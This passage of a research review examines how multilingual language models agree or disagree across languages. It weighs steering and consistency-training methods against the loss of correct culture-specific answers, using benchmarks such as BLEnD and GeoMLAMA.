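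The language of the evidence mattered more than that of the claim. Qwen3-VL 4B was right 50.0% of the time with English evidence, on average over the nine claim languages, but only 34.8% with Tigrinya evidence, close to guessing among three labels. Accuracy was lower for evidence languages with a larger average difference from English, with a correlation of −0.986.

But adding the difference back recovered little of the loss. Qwen's accuracy with Tigrinya evidence rose by 1.8 points. Across the four languages with the least training text, the three models gained an average of 1.7 to 3.9 points. The distance from English is a good warning sign, but most of the loss isn't a simple shift that one vector can reverse. For languages with more training text, steering lowered Qwen's average F1 score by 0.7 points, mainly because the model did worse on *not enough information*.

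Steering can work better when it targets a specific step. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) traces errors in factual recall to two causes. The model may underuse the process that recalls the fact in English, or it may recall the fact and then mistranslate it. Adding one vector for each problem raised recall by more than 35 percent in the weakest language. Lim and colleagues steered small models towards the representations that languages share, which improved the models' reasoning and consistency with English.

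In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B's answers to English questions toward the answers it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions had several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. Steering moved the English answers closer to the target language's in eight of nine tests, but only after a search over 48 layers and 15 steering strengths.

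Telling the model to answer as someone from the target culture also worked in eight of nine tests, and Manev judged it the best method overall. If an instruction can bring out the other answer, the model already had access to that answer in English. In such cases, the language of the question affects which of several available answers the model gives.

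## Questions whose right answer depends on the language or place

The usual answer to whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal is yes if the question is asked in English and no if it is asked in Japanese. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* uses this example to show that different answers can both be right when the language hints at where the asker is. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, give the similar example of "What is the emergency number?" A model trained to match its English answers might answer 911 in every language.

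A consistency penalty discourages right answers that differ between languages. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to "yes" in English and 90% to "no" in Japanese, and both answers are right. Its two cross-entropies add up to 0.21, but the Jeffreys penalty is 3.52. With a penalty weight of 1, the total loss is lowest when the model assigns about 60% probability to each right answer, and a heavier penalty moves that probability closer to 50%.

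### Stating the place

One could reply that the tipping question is incomplete because it doesn't name a country. "Should I leave a tip in Japan?" has the same answer in every language, so a model that answers it differently in English and Japanese has made a mistake. Attaching evidence to a claim can also settle the answer. If the evidence is "Restaurants in Japan do not expect tips", the claim "Diners in Japan usually tip" is *refuted* in any language. XFEVER's claims come with evidence, so the right label doesn't depend on where the reader lives.

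When the question doesn't name a place, a system may be able to infer it from the user's profile or location. Language alone is a weaker clue, since a question in Spanish could come from Spain or Mexico. The model could also reply that tipping depends on the country and explain how. That answer would be right in every language, but it would get no credit on a test that allows only one short answer.

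Even when the question names the country, a model may have access to more knowledge in one language than in another. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages. Its local questions came mainly from regional exams and benchmarks, and each prompt named the country. For comparison, it used general questions from Global MMLU, a translated test of academic and professional subjects.

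Accuracy alone would mix up two things, how well a model handles a language and how much local knowledge it can reach through it. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model, language and kind of question. The probability of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. They then subtracted one gap from another:

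$$(\theta^{\text{local}}_{\ell} - \theta^{\text{local}}_{\text{en}}) - (\theta^{\text{general}}_{\ell} - \theta^{\text{general}}_{\text{en}})$$

The superscript gives the kind of question, and $\ell$ is the local language. In Telugu and Nepali, average ability was 1.22 below English on general questions but 0.27 below it on local ones. If a model had a 50% chance of getting a question right in English, those gaps would lower its chance to 23% on a general question and 43% on a local one. The difference between the gaps, 0.95, is the local language's advantage on local questions after adjusting for its general weakness. This advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

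The direction of translation may explain some of the local-language advantage. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the local questions were translated from the local language into English. Any benefit from reading a question in its original wording would therefore add to this advantage. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers reject poor translations, which reduces the problem, but a model may also have seen the original questions during training.

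If the advantage is real, pulling every answer towards the English one could replace good local answers with worse ones, even when the question names the place.

### Gains in shared knowledge, losses in local knowledge

Han and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They tested shared knowledge with Global MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what food is common in school cafeterias. In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, the options are answers from different countries. Han and colleagues removed the country names from the questions, so the language was the only clue to the place.

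They applied four methods to the base version of Gemma 3 12B, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. At run time, the first adds a vector that shifts the activations towards English. The second fine-tunes the model on 6,000 English instructions and responses, together with their translations. The third, CLO, trains the model to prefer a response in the language of the question over the same response in another language. The fourth, MidAlign, alternates ordinary fine-tuning with a loss that gives translations similar vectors in the middle layer.

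| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Steering towards English | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Translated instructions | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| CLO | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| MidAlign | 61.2% | 45.0% |

On average, every method's accuracy rose on Global MMLU and fell on BLEnD. CLO's accuracy on BLEnD fell most in Arabic, from 38.9% to 31.7%. About 40% of the BLEnD questions had an American or British answer among the options, and the three trained models picked that answer more often as training went on. This would be expected if training pulled them towards English.

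Spanish and Arabic had the lowest BLEnD scores before any training, at about 40% and 39%. Both are spoken in many countries, but the test accepted only the answers from Spain and Algeria. A model that assumed someone asking in Spanish was Mexican would lose points for a reasonable guess.

It's also unclear how much of the loss alignment caused. CLO and MidAlign used a learning rate ten times as high as the one for translated instructions, so some of their larger losses may be ordinary forgetting. Forgetting can't explain the 0.6-point loss from steering, though, because steering doesn't change the weights.

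Han and colleagues then tried to restore the local answers. They computed the average difference between activations for questions with and without the country's name, and added it to the activations at layer 28 of the model's 48 layers. BLEnD accuracy rose from 47.6% to 55.3% for the original model, from 46.9% to 54.5% for the model trained on translated instructions, and from 44.3% to 51.9% for CLO. Global MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

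They conclude that alignment suppresses local knowledge more than it erases it. But all three models gained about 7.6 points, so the gaps that training had opened between them stayed the same size. The vector seems to substitute for naming the country, which helps any model, rather than specifically repairing what alignment damaged.

### A study that found little loss

The models in the September 2026 comparison were trained only on questions that have the same answer everywhere, then tested on questions whose answers vary by place. The first test, GeoMLAMA, has 125 questions in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili about customs and geography. One is about what time of day people normally shower, and the right answer for China is evening. The prompts named no country, as in Han and colleagues' experiment.

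Post-training did not systematically lower accuracy on GeoMLAMA. English-pivot training changed it by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, depending on the model and the training data. DCO had mixed effects, with a largest reported drop of 2.6 points. INCLINE, the run-time correction, lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points when fitted on BMLAMA. It also did badly on ordinary factual questions, so the drop probably isn't specific to local knowledge.

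The researchers separately tested Qwen2.5 7B, after training on BMLAMA, on questions whose right answers differ between two languages. For English and Chinese, DCO changed accuracy by half a point at most and raised RankC by 4.8 points. Higher consistency is not an improvement on these questions, because the right answers differ. RankC was 61% before training, and two rankings with different top answers can score at most 37%, so the model must already have given the same top answer in both languages on at least 39% of the questions.

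In Persian, the model got only 16% of such questions right before training. Random guessing on a question with four options, like the one about showering, would be right 25% of the time. The model therefore had little local knowledge to lose in training.

The second test covered only DCO and used 500 BLEnD questions without answer options. For Qwen and Aya, accuracy outside English changed by at most 0.7 points. For Gemma 3 4B, trained on the commonsense questions of XCSQA, it fell by 4.3 points, from 48.6% to 44.3%. Gemma also had the largest rise in measured similarity between its answers across languages, which fits the worry about excessive agreement. The drop could also come from the change in answer format, because training used option letters and this test required words or phrases.

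### Why the two studies may differ

The September 2026 comparison suggests that open-ended questions reveal a loss that questions with fixed options hide. But Han and colleagues found losses on multiple-choice questions, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

The training methods are a more likely explanation. MidAlign makes the internal vectors for translated sentences similar, whatever the sentences are about, so it may weaken the signal a model uses to infer which country is meant. DCO changes the probabilities of particular answers to particular questions, and its training target keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. Han and colleagues also trained on seven languages at once, whereas the models tested on GeoMLAMA and BLEnD were each trained on English and one other language.

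The two studies also used different models. Han and colleagues used a base model with 12 billion parameters, while the other study used instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion. The larger model may have had more local knowledge to lose.

GeoMLAMA is also too small to reliably detect a loss of 3 points in one language, because an accuracy of 50% on 125 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Han and colleagues had about 20,000 test items per language, although many of these repeat a question with different options. The most useful next experiment would be to train Gemma 3 12B with DCO and test it on Han and colleagues' version of BLEnD.

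The September 2026 comparison offers another explanation for its small losses. A linear classifier could separate GeoMLAMA's local questions from its universal ones, using either their words or the models' activations, so training on one kind may barely affect the other. This evidence is weak because each question's activations contain thousands of numbers, and with only 125 questions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it was fitted on. The researchers also warn that names or translation style could explain the separation.

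### Training for agreement on cultural questions

Two methods train directly on cultural questions, but they are meant to correct different errors. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) addresses the case where the user's country is known. If a model is told that the user is British but answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, the language has overridden the user's identity.

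The C-3PO method gives a model multiple-choice BLEnD questions in eight languages, with the country names removed. The option the model picks in the most languages becomes the preferred answer, provided the model picks it in at least two languages and no other option ties with it. DPO then trains the model to prefer that answer in every language.

Resck and colleagues measure agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

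$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers over all pairs of languages, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, about 0.25 with four options. An invalid answer never counts as a match. A kappa of 0.58 therefore means about 69% of pairs match.

The table shows the results before and after C-3PO. Persona match is how often a model chose a given country's answer when told to be a person from that country. BLEnD accuracy is measured on questions that name the country, and covers the eight countries used in training.

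| Model | Kappa | Persona match | BLEnD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

All three models became more consistent, but Llama became less accurate on local knowledge and matched the persona less often. A softer version of the vote recovered most of the loss. It weights each language's probabilities by the model's confidence in that language and drops questions where the top two options are close. With this version, Llama's persona match reached 48.2% and its BLEnD accuracy 67.9%, with no significant change in consistency.

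Even when the prompt states the place, so that only one answer is right, a model may not give that answer. Telling the untrained models which nationality to adopt raised kappa, averaged over eight nationalities, only from 0.31 to 0.32 for Qwen and from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma.

C-3PO's training questions don't match its aim well. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an answer to the language is often appropriate when the user's identity is unknown, and they recommend consistency training only where a persona defines the expected culture. But the training questions contain neither a persona nor a country. Adding a persona to each one would target the intended error more precisely, and might also help a model like Llama keep following personas.

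Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, correct a different error, in which a model gets a local fact right in the local language but wrong in English. They have Llama 3.1 8B answer each cultural question several times in both languages, and they treat the language with the more similar answers as the stronger one. They then translate the most typical answer from that language and train the model to give it in the weaker language. They also train the model to criticise its earlier answer.

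On BLEnD's short-answer questions, accuracy in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9% and improved for all 16 regions. When Soegeng and colleagues chose the target answer at random instead of by the consistency test, English accuracy reached only 55.9%, so the test does seem to select better answers.

The other languages gained nothing overall. The reported average for local languages is flat, at 45.7% before and 45.9% after, but it includes the United States and the United Kingdom, where the local language is English. Without them, it slips from 40.7% to 40.5%, and accuracy fell in nine of the 14 remaining regions:

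| Region (language) | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 91 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Assam (Assamese) | 1 | 16.6% | 13.4% |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 72 | 24.6% | 21.3% |
| West Java (Sundanese) | 1 | 28.6% | 25.1% |
| China (Chinese) | 883 | 60.1% | 55.7% |
| Spain (Spanish) | 1,269, shared with Mexico | 62.9% | 72.3% |

Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in low-resource languages to a lack of training data. This is plausible for Assam and West Java, but it doesn't explain the result for China, which had the third-largest set of examples and the largest fall. The direction of transfer might explain it. About four fifths of the 5,007 cultural examples are listed under local languages. If those are the languages being trained, their target answers came from English, and most of the training transferred answers from English to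 local languages rather than the reverse.

A model can be very consistent because it repeats the same stereotype every time. Comparing self-consistency with accuracy on a small labelled set in each language would show where self-consistency is a reliable sign of a correct answer.

### Choosing training pairs

A penalty for disagreement makes sense only when the label should survive translation. A developer can build this into the training loss by giving each text its own label and switching the penalty off where the labels may differ:

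$$L = -\log p_y - \log \tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}} + \lambda\, m\, R(p, \tilde{p})$$

For a claim with translated evidence, the labels $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the same and $m$ is 1. For the tipping question without a country, the labels are "yes" and "no" and $m$ is 0, so the model can learn both answers without a penalty for the difference. None of these studies tested such a switch, but it adds almost no computation.

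Deciding which pairs to exempt from the penalty is harder. Global MMLU has human labels for questions that don't depend on culture, and a developer could have people label a sample of other training data in the same way. Many of the questions that do depend on culture need only a small change. For example, adding "in Japan" to both versions of the tipping question gives them the same correct answer, so the penalty can apply to that pair again.

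For repaired questions like these, English shouldn't automatically be the reference. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the local language is often the better source, although a model may be so weak in Amharic or Assamese that its English answer is more reliable. The developer could choose the reference for each language by testing the model on a small set of local questions with known answers.

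Some local questions that don't name a place should be kept out of training and used as a test. If accuracy on them falls while agreement between languages rises, the penalty is removing correct differences. Results should be reported for each language, because an average can hide losses. In Soegeng and colleagues' experiment, gains in Spanish hid losses in Amharic and Chinese.
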